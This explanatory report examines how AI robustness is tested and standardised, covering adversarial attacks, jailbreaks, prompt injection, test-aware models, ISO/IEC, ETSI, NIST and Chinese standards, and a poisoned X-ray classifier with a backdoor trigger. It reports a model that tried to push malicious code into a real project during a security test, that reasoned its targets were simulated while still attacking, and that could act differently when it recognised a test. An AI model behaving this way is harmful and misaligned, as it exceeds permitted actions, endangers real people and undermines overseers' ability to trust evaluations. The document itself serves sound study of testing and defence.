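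Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2018, 2019 and 2020 papers, so much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. But Croce and Hein worked separately, and their retests support the same conclusion.

The 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues sets out rules for testing defences better. Developers should state a precise threat model, assume that the attacker knows the defence, and try as hard as they can to break it. They should use several quite different attacks, not just the one they trained against. They should also report accuracy without any attack, and publish the code and trained model so that others can check the result. Some rules are checks on the attack itself. If allowing larger changes to the input doesn't make the attack succeed more often, something is wrong with the attack.

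Carlini and colleagues warn against using their checklist as a test-method standard, although it looks like a draft of one. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could satisfy all of them and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all. The first item is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly.

Athalye and colleagues had earlier listed five warning signs that a defence was only hiding its gradients, and had cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had similarly started to treat the absence of those signs as enough evidence that a defence wasn't hiding its gradients. They concluded that the list can't support a conclusive test.

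A standard test method has to give comparable results in different laboratories. But Tramèr and colleagues say that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence, so the result depends on the tester's skill. The 2021 program that beat AutoAttack on 10 models suggests they overstated this, since it automated part of the work. However, it built its attacks from existing techniques, so it could still fail to break a defence that requires a new one.

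### Why language models are harder to test

An X-ray classifier does one task, and each image has one right answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that large language models have made the robustness problem harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of research may bring little progress. Carlini also co-authored this paper.

Robustness is harder to define for language models because testers must decide what counts as a failure. Much of the research concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards, and "harmful" has no formal definition. There is also no natural limit on the input to use as ε, the largest change to an input that a formal robustness test allows. If a model should never give certain instructions, it should refuse however the user phrases the request, so the test must cover every possible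 text.

Robustness is harder to test in language models than in image models because testers can't search the possible attacks as well. A program that follows the gradient usually finds worse cases for an image model than a person can, but Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still beat automated attacks on language models. An automated test therefore gives an upper bound on a language model's robustness that may be far too high, and the result of a manual test depends on who the testers are and how long they spend on it.

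Language models are hard to test for robustness partly because testers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. These judges make more mistakes than people do, and an attacker can fool them. If a developer protects a model with a filter that resembles the judge, the model can score almost perfectly and still give harmful answers that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would also score perfectly, so the test has to measure usefulness too. But people use language models for too many things to cover in one test set. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second laboratory may be testing a different model from the first.

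With prompt injection, it is easier to tell whether an attack has succeeded. For example, if an attacker wants an AI agent to send an unauthorised email, the tester can check whether the agent sent it. But the attacker can hide instructions in almost any text the agent reads, so the number of possible attacks is still unlimited.

Test results support this pessimism. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) retested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Stronger attacks, designed for each defence and backed by considerable resources, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Athalye and colleagues had found the same pattern in image classifiers seven years earlier.

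Rando and colleagues discuss the objection that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but say that the worst case has barely improved. The distinction matters less for some uses than they imply. If an attack that used to take five minutes now takes an expert a week, many attackers will give up, and a company may reasonably pay for that protection. But a standard would then have to measure the attacker's effort, which varies between people and falls once somebody publishes a working method.

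Another objection is that researchers could set artificial limits on attacks against language models, as they did for changes to pixels, but have chosen to study realistic attackers instead. Rando and colleagues largely agree, and recommend narrow, formally defined problems for scientific work because researchers can at least measure progress on them. A standard built on such a problem would be repeatable, but passing it would show little about attackers who ignore the limit.

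### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving in the test as it would in use. An X-ray classifier does, because it applies the same calculation to every image. A language model that can reason about its situation may detect signs of a test and act differently. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, but a language model can change its behaviour in a test without anyone programming it to.

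cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates two properties. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Evaluation invariance is the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it thinks so. A very aware model is still testable if it is invariant.

In 96% of episodes in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That figure measures only awareness, but Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring its effect on behaviour. According to cheema, reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal state found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts that awareness of a test had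 shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Another AI model assigned these scores, and cheema complains that Anthropic barely reports whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

A good test result can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Newer models behaved better when researchers replayed the situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised the test.

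A failure is easier to interpret than a pass and is stronger evidence, as with attacks on images. A developer might still try to excuse a failure by saying that the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

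### A dated test that promises less

A standard could set a test procedure and a date for the next test, as a roadworthiness inspection does, without promising security. A certificate for the X-ray classifier might record that on 1 March version 3.2 read 600 of 1,000 X-rays correctly under attack A, with changes of up to 2% per pixel. It might also require the developer to retest the model within six months or after any change to it. If someone then discovers attack B, the certificate is still accurate. The committee adds attack B to the procedure, and the next certificate records that the model read 45% of the X-rays correctly.

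Tamponi and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for European standards. General standards would set the terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the changes that matter there. A shared collection of tests would supply the methods. Standards bodies would keep it up to date, and companies could propose additions. Tamponi and colleagues want the collection to be separate from the standards because benchmarks can become obsolete within months, much faster than a committee can revise a standard.

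This would be clearly better than having no test, because it would expose models with no defence and let hospitals compare two products that had been through the same procedure. But the comparison would also hold only for a limited time, because new attacks can reverse the order of models on a leaderboard, as Talluri notes.

The greater weakness is that developers would know the test in advance. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model trained against one attack can do well on that attack without becoming robust, and such a model could pass a fixed test. A standard could reduce the problem by also requiring an independent team to spend a set number of days trying to break the model. The fixed test would still give comparable figures, and the team would catch some of the models tuned to pass it. Because two teams might reach different results, their work would better suit a rule that any serious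 failure must be fixed than a numerical pass mark.

A pass mark is much easier to justify when nobody is attacking the model. Scanners and patients, for example, don't adapt to a model's defences. A laboratory can collect X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, measure the model's accuracy on them, and calculate the sampling error. A pass would be fairly good evidence that the model is accurate enough for use in similar hospitals, though a committee still has to decide how much accuracy is enough, and the test needs repeating when equipment or patients change.

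The proposal fits language models least well. A certificate for version 3.2 lapses when the company updates the model, possibly without notice, and a model that can recognise tests may recognise a published procedure especially easily. A dated test could still record which attacks succeeded against a named version, and the developer could not dismiss those failures by citing a better average.

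## What do the international standards for testing neural networks say?

A dated test needs a procedure that different laboratories can follow, and the closest to this is the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. The series comes from SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on.

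| Part | Subject | Kind of document | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of methods | Technical report, for information | Published March 2021 |
| 2 | Formal methods (proofs) | International Standard | Published August 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft International Standard | Voting closed 28 April 2026 |

In June 2026, ISO's list of the subcommittee's projects showed no revision of Parts 1 or 2 under way. It listed ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 at stage 40.60, which means the national bodies have finished voting on it. The committee can still change the text in response to their comments.

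### Part 1: a workflow

*Overview* (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines robustness as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No system could do that literally, so the report gives testers a process for narrowing the definition. A tester states the goals and picks the measures, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them, and decides whether the model met the goals.

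If a model fails a test, the tester returns to an earlier step and may change the measures or plan new tests. This makes sense during development, when a failed test may show that the goal was poorly worded. It would be a weakness in certification, because a developer could keep changing the measure until the model passed.

The report sorts tests into statistical, formal and empirical methods. For the X-ray classifier, a statistical test might count its errors on 1,000 X-rays from another hospital. A formal test might try to prove that no change of up to 2% per pixel alters its answer on a given X-ray. In an empirical test, radiologists might use the classifier for a month and give their opinion, which another group might not share. The drafters recommend combining methods because each covers only part of robustness.

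The report also gives an example of a goal that is too vague: that a network must cope with inputs unlike its training data. A network could meet this goal completely or not at all, depending on which inputs the tester picks. The report acknowledges that tests are unlikely to cover enough possible inputs to guarantee anything, and that proofs usually need approximations. CEN and CENELEC adopted the report in December 2023, but it is still background information and sets no requirements for developers.

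### Part 2: what a tester has to prove

Part 2, *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (ISO/IEC, 2023), contains both requirements, which ISO documents mark with "shall", and recommendations, which they mark with "should". ISO/IEC drafted it with JTC 21, the European committee that is also working on a robustness standard for the AI Act.

A tester using formal methods describes the network mathematically, states the property to prove, and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Part 2 defines four properties:

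- **Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. For the X-ray classifier, the label should survive a little noise.
- **Sensitivity** is the extent to which the output varies, for example how far the stated probability of pneumonia moves.
- **Relevance** is the order of importance of the inputs, such as whether the pixels that matter most lie in the lungs.
- **Reachability** applies to systems that act repeatedly. It concerns whether an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, say, could ever steer it into a collision.

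Experts can disagree about relevance, since two networks may rely on different pixels and both be acceptable. The drafters suggest that experts could vote to settle such disagreements.

The tester must describe the range of inputs by clearly defined attributes. A stability criterion must state the ranges of inputs and outputs and the property expected, and a sensitivity criterion must state its thresholds. Anyone comparing two networks must use the same task, range of inputs and objective for both. These rules are useful because a claim of proven robustness means very little without the range of inputs. But the tester chooses that range, so someone who proves that an X-ray's label stays the same under changes of 0.1% per pixel complies as fully as someone who proves it for 2%.

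### How a program proves robustness

The simplest kind of proof passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, each of which may move by 0.1 in either direction, and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which both compute max(0, x₁ − x₂). The output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.1, and a positive output means "pneumonia". Because the hidden units always give the same value, the true output is always 0.1.

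The program works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

- x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
- x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.4.
- The output lies between 0 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3 and 0.4 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.5.

The answer "pneumonia" never changes, but the program can't certify this because its calculated range for the output includes negative numbers. The range is too wide because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as if one could be 0 while the other was 0.4. The true output still always lies inside the range. If the network added 0.5 instead of 0.1, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.9 and the program could certify the answer.

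Interval arithmetic takes only about twice as much computation as running the network normally. But the ranges tend to widen with every layer, so on a deep network they are often too wide to be useful unless the developers trained the network for this kind of proof.

A tighter method carries formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the example, x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so both units equal x₁ − x₂. They cancel, and the program computes an output of exactly 0.1.

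This gets harder if each input may move by 0.2, because x₁ − x₂ then runs from −0.2 to 0.6, and max(0, x₁ − x₂) bends at zero. The program encloses the bent line between straight ones, which leaves a gap of up to 0.15 between a unit's true value and its upper limit. It then has to allow for h₁ being 0 while h₂ is 0.15, so it can only guarantee an output of at least −0.05, which is again inconclusive.

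It can still find a proof by splitting the problem at the bend. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, both units equal x₁ − x₂ and cancel. If x₁ is smaller, both are zero, so the output is 0.1 in either case.

Splitting makes exact proofs require a lot of computation. Each unit with a bend inside its range can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Good programs rule out most cases without examining them, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, worked on collision-avoidance networks with 300 units, and some of its proofs took hours.

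Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN combine linear bounds with splitting the problem into smaller cases, and run on graphics processors. They can handle image networks with millions of parameters, and the yearly competition for verifiers has included a network with about 138 million. But size is a poor guide to difficulty, because a tool may run out of time on a small network yet finish quickly on a much larger one if the permitted change to the input is tiny.

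Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of size by certifying a different classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an X-ray, has the network label each copy, and takes a majority vote. The larger the majority, the further an attacker would have to move the X-ray to overturn it:

certified distance = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the distance is about 0.58. The method works for a network of any size, but it can need tens of thousands of noisy copies per image. The certificate also has a small probability of being wrong, which the tester chooses.

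The distance is also measured differently, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. On an X-ray 224 pixels square, changing every pixel by 2% gives a distance of 4.48, far beyond the certified 0.58. If every pixel changes by the same amount, a distance of 0.58 allows only about 0.26% per pixel.

### What a proof covers

Proofs can set a lower limit on robust accuracy, which attacks can't do. In the earlier invented example, the model still read 450 of 1,000 X-rays correctly after attacks A and B. Suppose a verifier now proves that 300 of those 450 withstand every permitted change but runs out of time on the other 150. The model's robust accuracy on the 1,000 X-rays is then between 30% and 45%. It would fail a pass mark of 50% and meet one of 25%, but nobody could say whether it met one of 40%.

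Most such proofs are local, which means that each covers a single example and the permitted changes around it. In Part 2's example, a program might prove that the network still recognises a car when a photograph of it is rotated by up to 5 degrees, but the proof doesn't extend to any other photograph. Similarly, proofs for 1,000 test X-rays don't cover the next patient's. A global proof would cover every possible input. It is more realistic for collision avoidance, where each input has a meaning and engineers can state its valid values, than for X-rays, where nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a chest.

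Transformers, the networks behind large language models, are even harder to verify. The drafters say the hardest part is self-attention, the step in which a transformer weighs each part of a text against the others. A faster verifier would solve only part of the problem for a language model, because someone would still have to define "harmful" mathematically.

### Part 3: thresholds that the developer sets

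Statistical tests take less work than proofs and can be used on any network. The draft of Part 3, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers their use throughout a model's life.

The developer must first document the robustness objectives and how to measure them. Before release, the developer must test each relevant condition separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. The X-ray classifier, for example, might be tested on images from an old scanner, on blurred images, and then on blurred images from an old scanner. Once the model is in use, the developer must regularly collect representative data and test the model on it against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If the model keeps learning, the tests must cover both the old data and the new. Repeated testing would catch some failures that a single test before release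 would miss, such as a gradual decline after a hospital replaces its scanners.

The draft distinguishes unusual conditions within a model's intended use from conditions outside it. For example, a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany should cope with background noise, which is within its intended use. Austrian German is outside that use, but testing the recogniser on it helps Austrians judge how well it is likely to work for them.

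A tester can decide whether a model is robust by measuring how far its performance drops under new conditions. If the drop is smaller than a threshold set in advance, the model "shall be considered robust" in that respect. The draft gives no figure for the threshold, but requires it to suit the task and take account of existing knowledge and good practice. The developer must justify the threshold in writing.

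The pneumonia model from Guangzhou lost 18.4 points of accuracy on X-rays from abroad. It would count as robust if its developer had chosen a threshold of 20 points, but not 10. The draft also lets developers wait to set a threshold until they have measured the model's baseline performance. This is practical because developers often can't predict what is achievable, but it lets them pick a threshold they already expect to meet.

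A poor model can also have a small drop in accuracy. One that is 60% accurate everywhere has no drop, so the drop is useful only when reported with the model's accuracy.

The draft also describes counting how often a model fails a specific test. For example, a tester might swap neighbouring letters in a set of sentences and count how often a language system changes its answer. Two more specialised methods examine how well a network separates its data and how sharply its outputs curve. Testers should use these only to compare networks with each other.

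### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

Suppose a tester adds random noise to 3,000 X-rays and the classifier gets every one right. The failure rate might still not be zero, and a simple calculation shows how high it could be. If the true rate is p, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

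By the rule of three, if a model passes all of 3,000 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%, because a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

After only ten tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. The draft of Part 3 has testers compare the measured rate with the threshold, and it sets no minimum number of tests. Its requirement for representative data should discourage testing on only ten X-rays, but a tester who did so and saw no failures would measure a rate of zero, which is below any threshold. The committee could fix this by making testers compare the upper limit on the true rate with the threshold instead.

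The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 X-rays came from only 30 patients, they would amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. Finally, the rule assumes that the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, but an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that differ from the tests.

Random tests can easily miss a rare failure that an attacker would search for. Even if a model fails on only 0.1% of the permitted versions of one X-ray, the number of versions an attacker could use has about 52,000 digits.

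The draft includes methods for finding rare failures. One is multi-level splitting, in which the tester draws random changes, keeps the tenth that bring the model closest to a wrong answer, draws new changes around those, and repeats. If it takes six rounds to reach failures, the failure rate is about one in a million. Any failure found this way is real, so the method works partly as an attack. But the rate still describes random changes, and finding no failure doesn't prove that none exist. The draft describes these methods as "not sound", meaning that they give no guarantee. It also states that they can explore the entire input space, but any sample covers almost none of a space that large.

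The draft covers deliberate attacks in two sentences at the end. A tester can measure the share of inputs the model gets wrong under a fixed maximum change, and can use attacks such as the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent. The fast gradient sign method is the single-step recipe given earlier for making an adversarial example, and projected gradient descent repeats the step. The clause does not require the tester to use the stronger of the two, to combine attacks, or to design one for the model's particular defence. This is the draft's most serious gap, because many published defences survived weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. SC 42 has begun a separate document on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, but it was at an early stage on ISO's June list.

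### A method without a level

The series describes how to measure robustness but deliberately sets no level for a model to reach because, according to Part 1, different organisations and situations need different goals. A spam filter, for example, shouldn't have the same pass mark as an X-ray classifier.

Part 3 has no pass mark and, unlike the test method for car brakes, which also has none, it doesn't ensure comparable results in different laboratories. Two laboratories following it could choose different X-rays, attacks, kinds of noise and numbers of tests, and report very different figures for the same classifier. Before a regulator could turn the series into a requirement for X-ray classifiers by adding a pass mark, someone would have to specify the test data, the permitted changes and the minimum set of attacks for that use.

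An older German document gives attacks more prominence. DIN, the German standards institute, published DIN SPEC 92001-2 in December 2020. A DIN SPEC is quicker to produce than a full standard because a small group can write it without the usual wide consensus. This one divides robustness into adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberately manipulated inputs, and corruption robustness, which concerns noise and other unintended changes. It sets requirements for both over a model's life, but covers AI in every industry and, like the ISO/IEC series, has no numerical pass mark.

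## What do the security standards require of developers?

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers deliberate attacks only briefly. Security standards cover them at greater length, but until recently few dealt with machine learning.

ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023) is a review of published, draft and planned standards by the EU's cybersecurity agency. It found that general standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on managing an organisation's information security, could already reduce many of the risks because AI systems are software. The gaps were in areas where machine learning differs from other software. Developers had little guidance on applying the general standards to AI, no good way to trace data and model components through a system's life, and no agreed measures or test procedures for machine learning. ENISA's press release, *Mind the gap in standardisation of cybersecurity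 for artificial intelligence*, added that assessors might need further standards for their tools and skills.

Developers now have guidance, and several newer documents ask them to record where their data came from. Assessors now also have CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), which reviews the available methods and tools, and a method from ETSI (2026) for automatically checking that a system still complies as it changes. There is still a wide gap in measures and tests, because the ISO/IEC 24029 series lets the tester choose the attacks and the threshold.

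### ETSI's baseline

The main new European document is ETSI's EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which began as British policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines on secure AI development in November 2023, and the government then drafted a voluntary code. In a consultation from May to August 2024, 80% of respondents backed the plan, and between 83% and 90% backed each principle. The government afterwards added a principle on disposing of models and data, and published the final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025.

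ETSI (2025) turned the code into a technical specification that April. It adopted the full European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, after a three-month approval procedure, and ETSI (2026) announced it in January. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Most of its wording still comes from the UK code. EN 304 223 is separate from prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act.

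The standard divides its 13 principles into 72 provisions across five phases of a system's life. A developer who wants to claim compliance has to meet every "shall" provision that applies but may ignore a "should" provision, which, as in ISO documents, is only a recommendation. The standard itself doesn't require anyone to claim compliance.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only a "should" |
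|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Train staff; design for security; assess threats; keep humans responsible | 18 | 8 |
| Development | Track assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | Inform and support users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | Issue updates; monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models securely | 2 | 0 |

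The requirements are mostly about organisation and records. All six provisions on the supply chain contain a "shall", but only two of the six on testing do. Developers must test whatever they release as part of a security assessment, and organisations must test it again before deploying it. Using independent testers is only recommended, as is checking whether a model's outputs would let someone reconstruct its training data. An organisation that runs a system must keep logs but need not analyse them for signs of an attack.

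ETSI assigns these duties to roles. For the X-ray classifier, the company that trains it is the developer and the hospital is the system operator. Whoever controls the training data is a data custodian, which could be the company or the hospital. The radiologists are end-users. Patients don't fit any of the roles, because ETSI defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on them. ETSI copied this wording from the UK code, and it is probably a slip.

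Some of the developer's duties are specific enough for an outsider to check. The company must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. If customers can query its model over the internet, it must take steps against attacks by that route, such as limiting how fast they can send queries, which would slow down an attacker trying to copy the classifier. The company must also publish a cryptographic hash of each model component it supplies. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The hospital can therefore check that it received the file the company released, but not that the file was safe.

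The provision closest to a robustness requirement is much vaguer. Developers and operators must ensure that systems "are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", unexpected inputs and failures. ETSI doesn't specify any attack, strength of attack or acceptable failure rate. Operators choose protective measures partly by cost and by how much risk they are willing to take. ETSI makes no other standard compulsory, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series isn't among its 25 optional references. A separate specification meant to guide assessors, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade association techUK.

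### NIST's catalogue and drafts

The catalogue of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST doesn't require anything of developers. It mainly provides a shared vocabulary for other documents. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning and NISTAML.023 for poisoning that plants a backdoor.

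The catalogue also describes defences. Their design is improvised and often goes wrong, because there are no proofs of security to build on. Vassilev and colleagues list theoretical limits on robustness, trade-offs between robustness and other qualities, and the difficulty of evaluating defences among the field's main unsolved problems. A standard that required developers to use the catalogue's defences would therefore not make their models secure.

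NIST is using the catalogue to write more practical guidance. Its publication SP 800-53 lists security controls that US federal agencies use for their computer systems, such as restricting access and keeping logs. An overlay selects the controls that matter in a particular situation and explains how to apply them. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which includes classifiers. The outline discusses 11 controls, matching each to attacks in the catalogue, and lists nearly 50 more as candidates.

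One of the 11 controls is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. NIST matches it to the threat of data poisoning, because fewer people can tamper with the training data. Another control, on quality metrics, is close to a pass mark, except that the organisation chooses both the measures and the levels. The measures can include resilience to known attacks, and NIST doesn't expect the organisation to deploy a model that falls short.

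NIST's second project applies its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes for security programmes, to AI. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) gives each outcome separate priorities from 1 to 3 for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI. For many outcomes, Megas and colleagues write only that standard cybersecurity practices apply, which fits ENISA's view that much of the problem is ordinary software security. They give top priority to vulnerabilities specific to AI and to records of where data came from.

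Both projects are running slowly. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026. NIST updated the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, and the January outline was still the latest text. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. The profile drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May, and its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives its status as "Reviewing Comments". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which changed the projects' titles but not the documents already published.

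### ISO/IEC 27090 and the Chinese standards

ISO/IEC 27090, the responsibility of the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on information security (SC 27), describes security threats to AI systems, their consequences, and ways to detect and reduce them. It reached the public enquiry stage in 2025. It gives developers guidance rather than requirements, so assessors can't certify a model against it.

China has gone further towards numerical limits. Its national standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, but Chinese regulators assess public generative AI services before allowing them to launch, and they have used the same committee's requirements to do so. A technical document from February 2024, on which the national standard builds, sets these pass marks:

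- **Training data:** inspectors check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- **Answers:** the provider tests the model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals:** the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

Together, the two limits on refusals stop a model from passing by refusing everything. The Chinese figures show that a committee can agree on numbers for AI security when it has the authority to decide what counts as a failure. In China, failures range from discrimination to political content that the authorities forbid.

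But these figures don't measure robustness to attack. The provider tests the model with a bank of prepared questions, and nobody has to search for the wording most likely to make it fail. A model could pass and still be jailbroken. In terms of the earlier formula, the test measures something closer to ordinary accuracy than to robust accuracy.

### A hospital buys a poisoned model

Suppose a company trains the X-ray classifier partly on a public collection that an attacker has tampered with. As in Tamang's experiment, 1% of the training images carry a small bright square, and here the attacker has labelled all the marked images "normal". The company sells the model to a hospital. The model is as accurate as advertised on ordinary X-rays, but it classifies almost any X-ray that has the square as normal.

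| Document | What the developer would have done | Would this have exposed the backdoor before the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI's EN 304 223 and the UK code | Recorded the data's source, checked and cleaned the data, and tested the model's security | Only if the checks or tests looked for backdoors |
| NIST's attack catalogue | Read about backdoor poisoning and the known defences | Only if the company chose to use a suitable defence |
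| NIST's overlay outline | Restricted access to the data and set its own quality measures | Only if those measures covered backdoors |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile draft | Recorded the data's source and looked for modified data | Only if the company had a clean copy to compare |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Considered guidance on detecting poisoning | Only if the company acted on it |
| China's generative-AI standard | Nothing, because a classifier is outside its scope | No |

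Testing for accuracy wouldn't help. ETSI requires both the company and the hospital to repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use, but the model will pass if none of the hospital's test images contains the square.

Restricting access wouldn't help either, since the images were already poisoned when the company downloaded them. A record of their source would help before the sale if the attacker had altered a copy on another website, because the company could find the changes by comparing that copy with the original publisher's files. It wouldn't help if the attacker had poisoned the original collection, because the two sets would match.

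Even if the Chinese rules on training data covered X-ray classifiers, the collection would probably pass. A random sample of 4,000 images would contain about 40 with the square. If inspectors spotted and rejected every one, 99% of the sample would still be acceptable, above the 96% pass mark. This limit works for offensive text, where a few bad items do little damage, but it is far too loose to keep out a backdoor.

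A method called activation clustering could have found the square. The company would train the model, run all the training images labelled "normal" through it, and record the values in one of its last layers. These values would reflect healthy lungs for clean images and the square for poisoned ones. A program that groups images by these values would tend to put the poisoned ones in a small group of their own, where a person would see the squares. The method can miss poisoned images that an attacker has designed to blend in. It also needs the training data, so the hospital couldn't easily use it. None of the documents requires this or any other particular test for backdoors.

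The ETSI standard would help much more after somebody discovered the tampering. It requires the company to document how it obtained public data, where the data came from and how the model uses it. It also recommends recording the web address and the date. Suppose a researcher reports that an attacker altered the collection on 1 March. If the company's records showed that it had downloaded its copy before then, it could tell the hospital that the model was unaffected. If it had downloaded the images later, it would know which versions of the model to withdraw and retrain. It would then have to supply a corrected version where possible and notify the hospital, which would have to pass the update on to its radiologists.

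A company without such records might not know whether it had used the poisoned images. ETSI says in the standard that it requires these records because developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". For this attack, then, the standard mostly limits the damage. It would shorten the time a hospital spent using a model known to be unsafe, but the backdoor could go unnoticed for years before that.

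### Many frameworks, few results

One criticism is that there are too many of these documents. A company that followed all the European and American ones would record the origin of its data under a provision of EN 304 223, an outcome in the Cyber AI Profile and probably a control in the overlays. Each document uses its own terms and divides up the work differently, which is a nuisance, especially for small companies. But the documents borrow heavily from one another, and one good record could satisfy all three.

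Separating security standards from robustness standards does more harm. EN 304 223 requires security testing but doesn't name a method, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series doesn't supply one. A developer could comply with both without finding out how the model performs against a strong attack.

The more serious criticism is that the documents require processes, not results. Tamang made this point about frameworks for managing AI, but it also applies to most of the security standards. Suppose one company spends a day running a simple attack on its X-ray model, while another pays an independent team to attack its model for three months. Both meet ETSI's requirement to test models as part of a security assessment. A hospital that knows only that both comply can't tell which model is more secure.

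One strong argument for process rules is that tests cannot detect some attacks. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its answers would reveal. A hospital could protect itself against such a backdoor only by controlling who trains its models and who supplies the parts. The proof concerns a dishonest trainer, not an honest company that has downloaded bad data, so it does not justify skipping tests for cruder backdoors like the bright square.

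Defenders of the standards can also reply that ordinary cybersecurity standards began in the same way. The closest precedent is the UK government's 2018 voluntary code for the security of internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras and baby monitors, which also had 13 points. ETSI made it a technical specification in 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in 2020, and then published a procedure for testing products against it. Since April 2024, UK law has required manufacturers to meet rules based on three of the points. They may not use default passwords that are easy to guess or the same on every product, and they must provide a way to report security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates.

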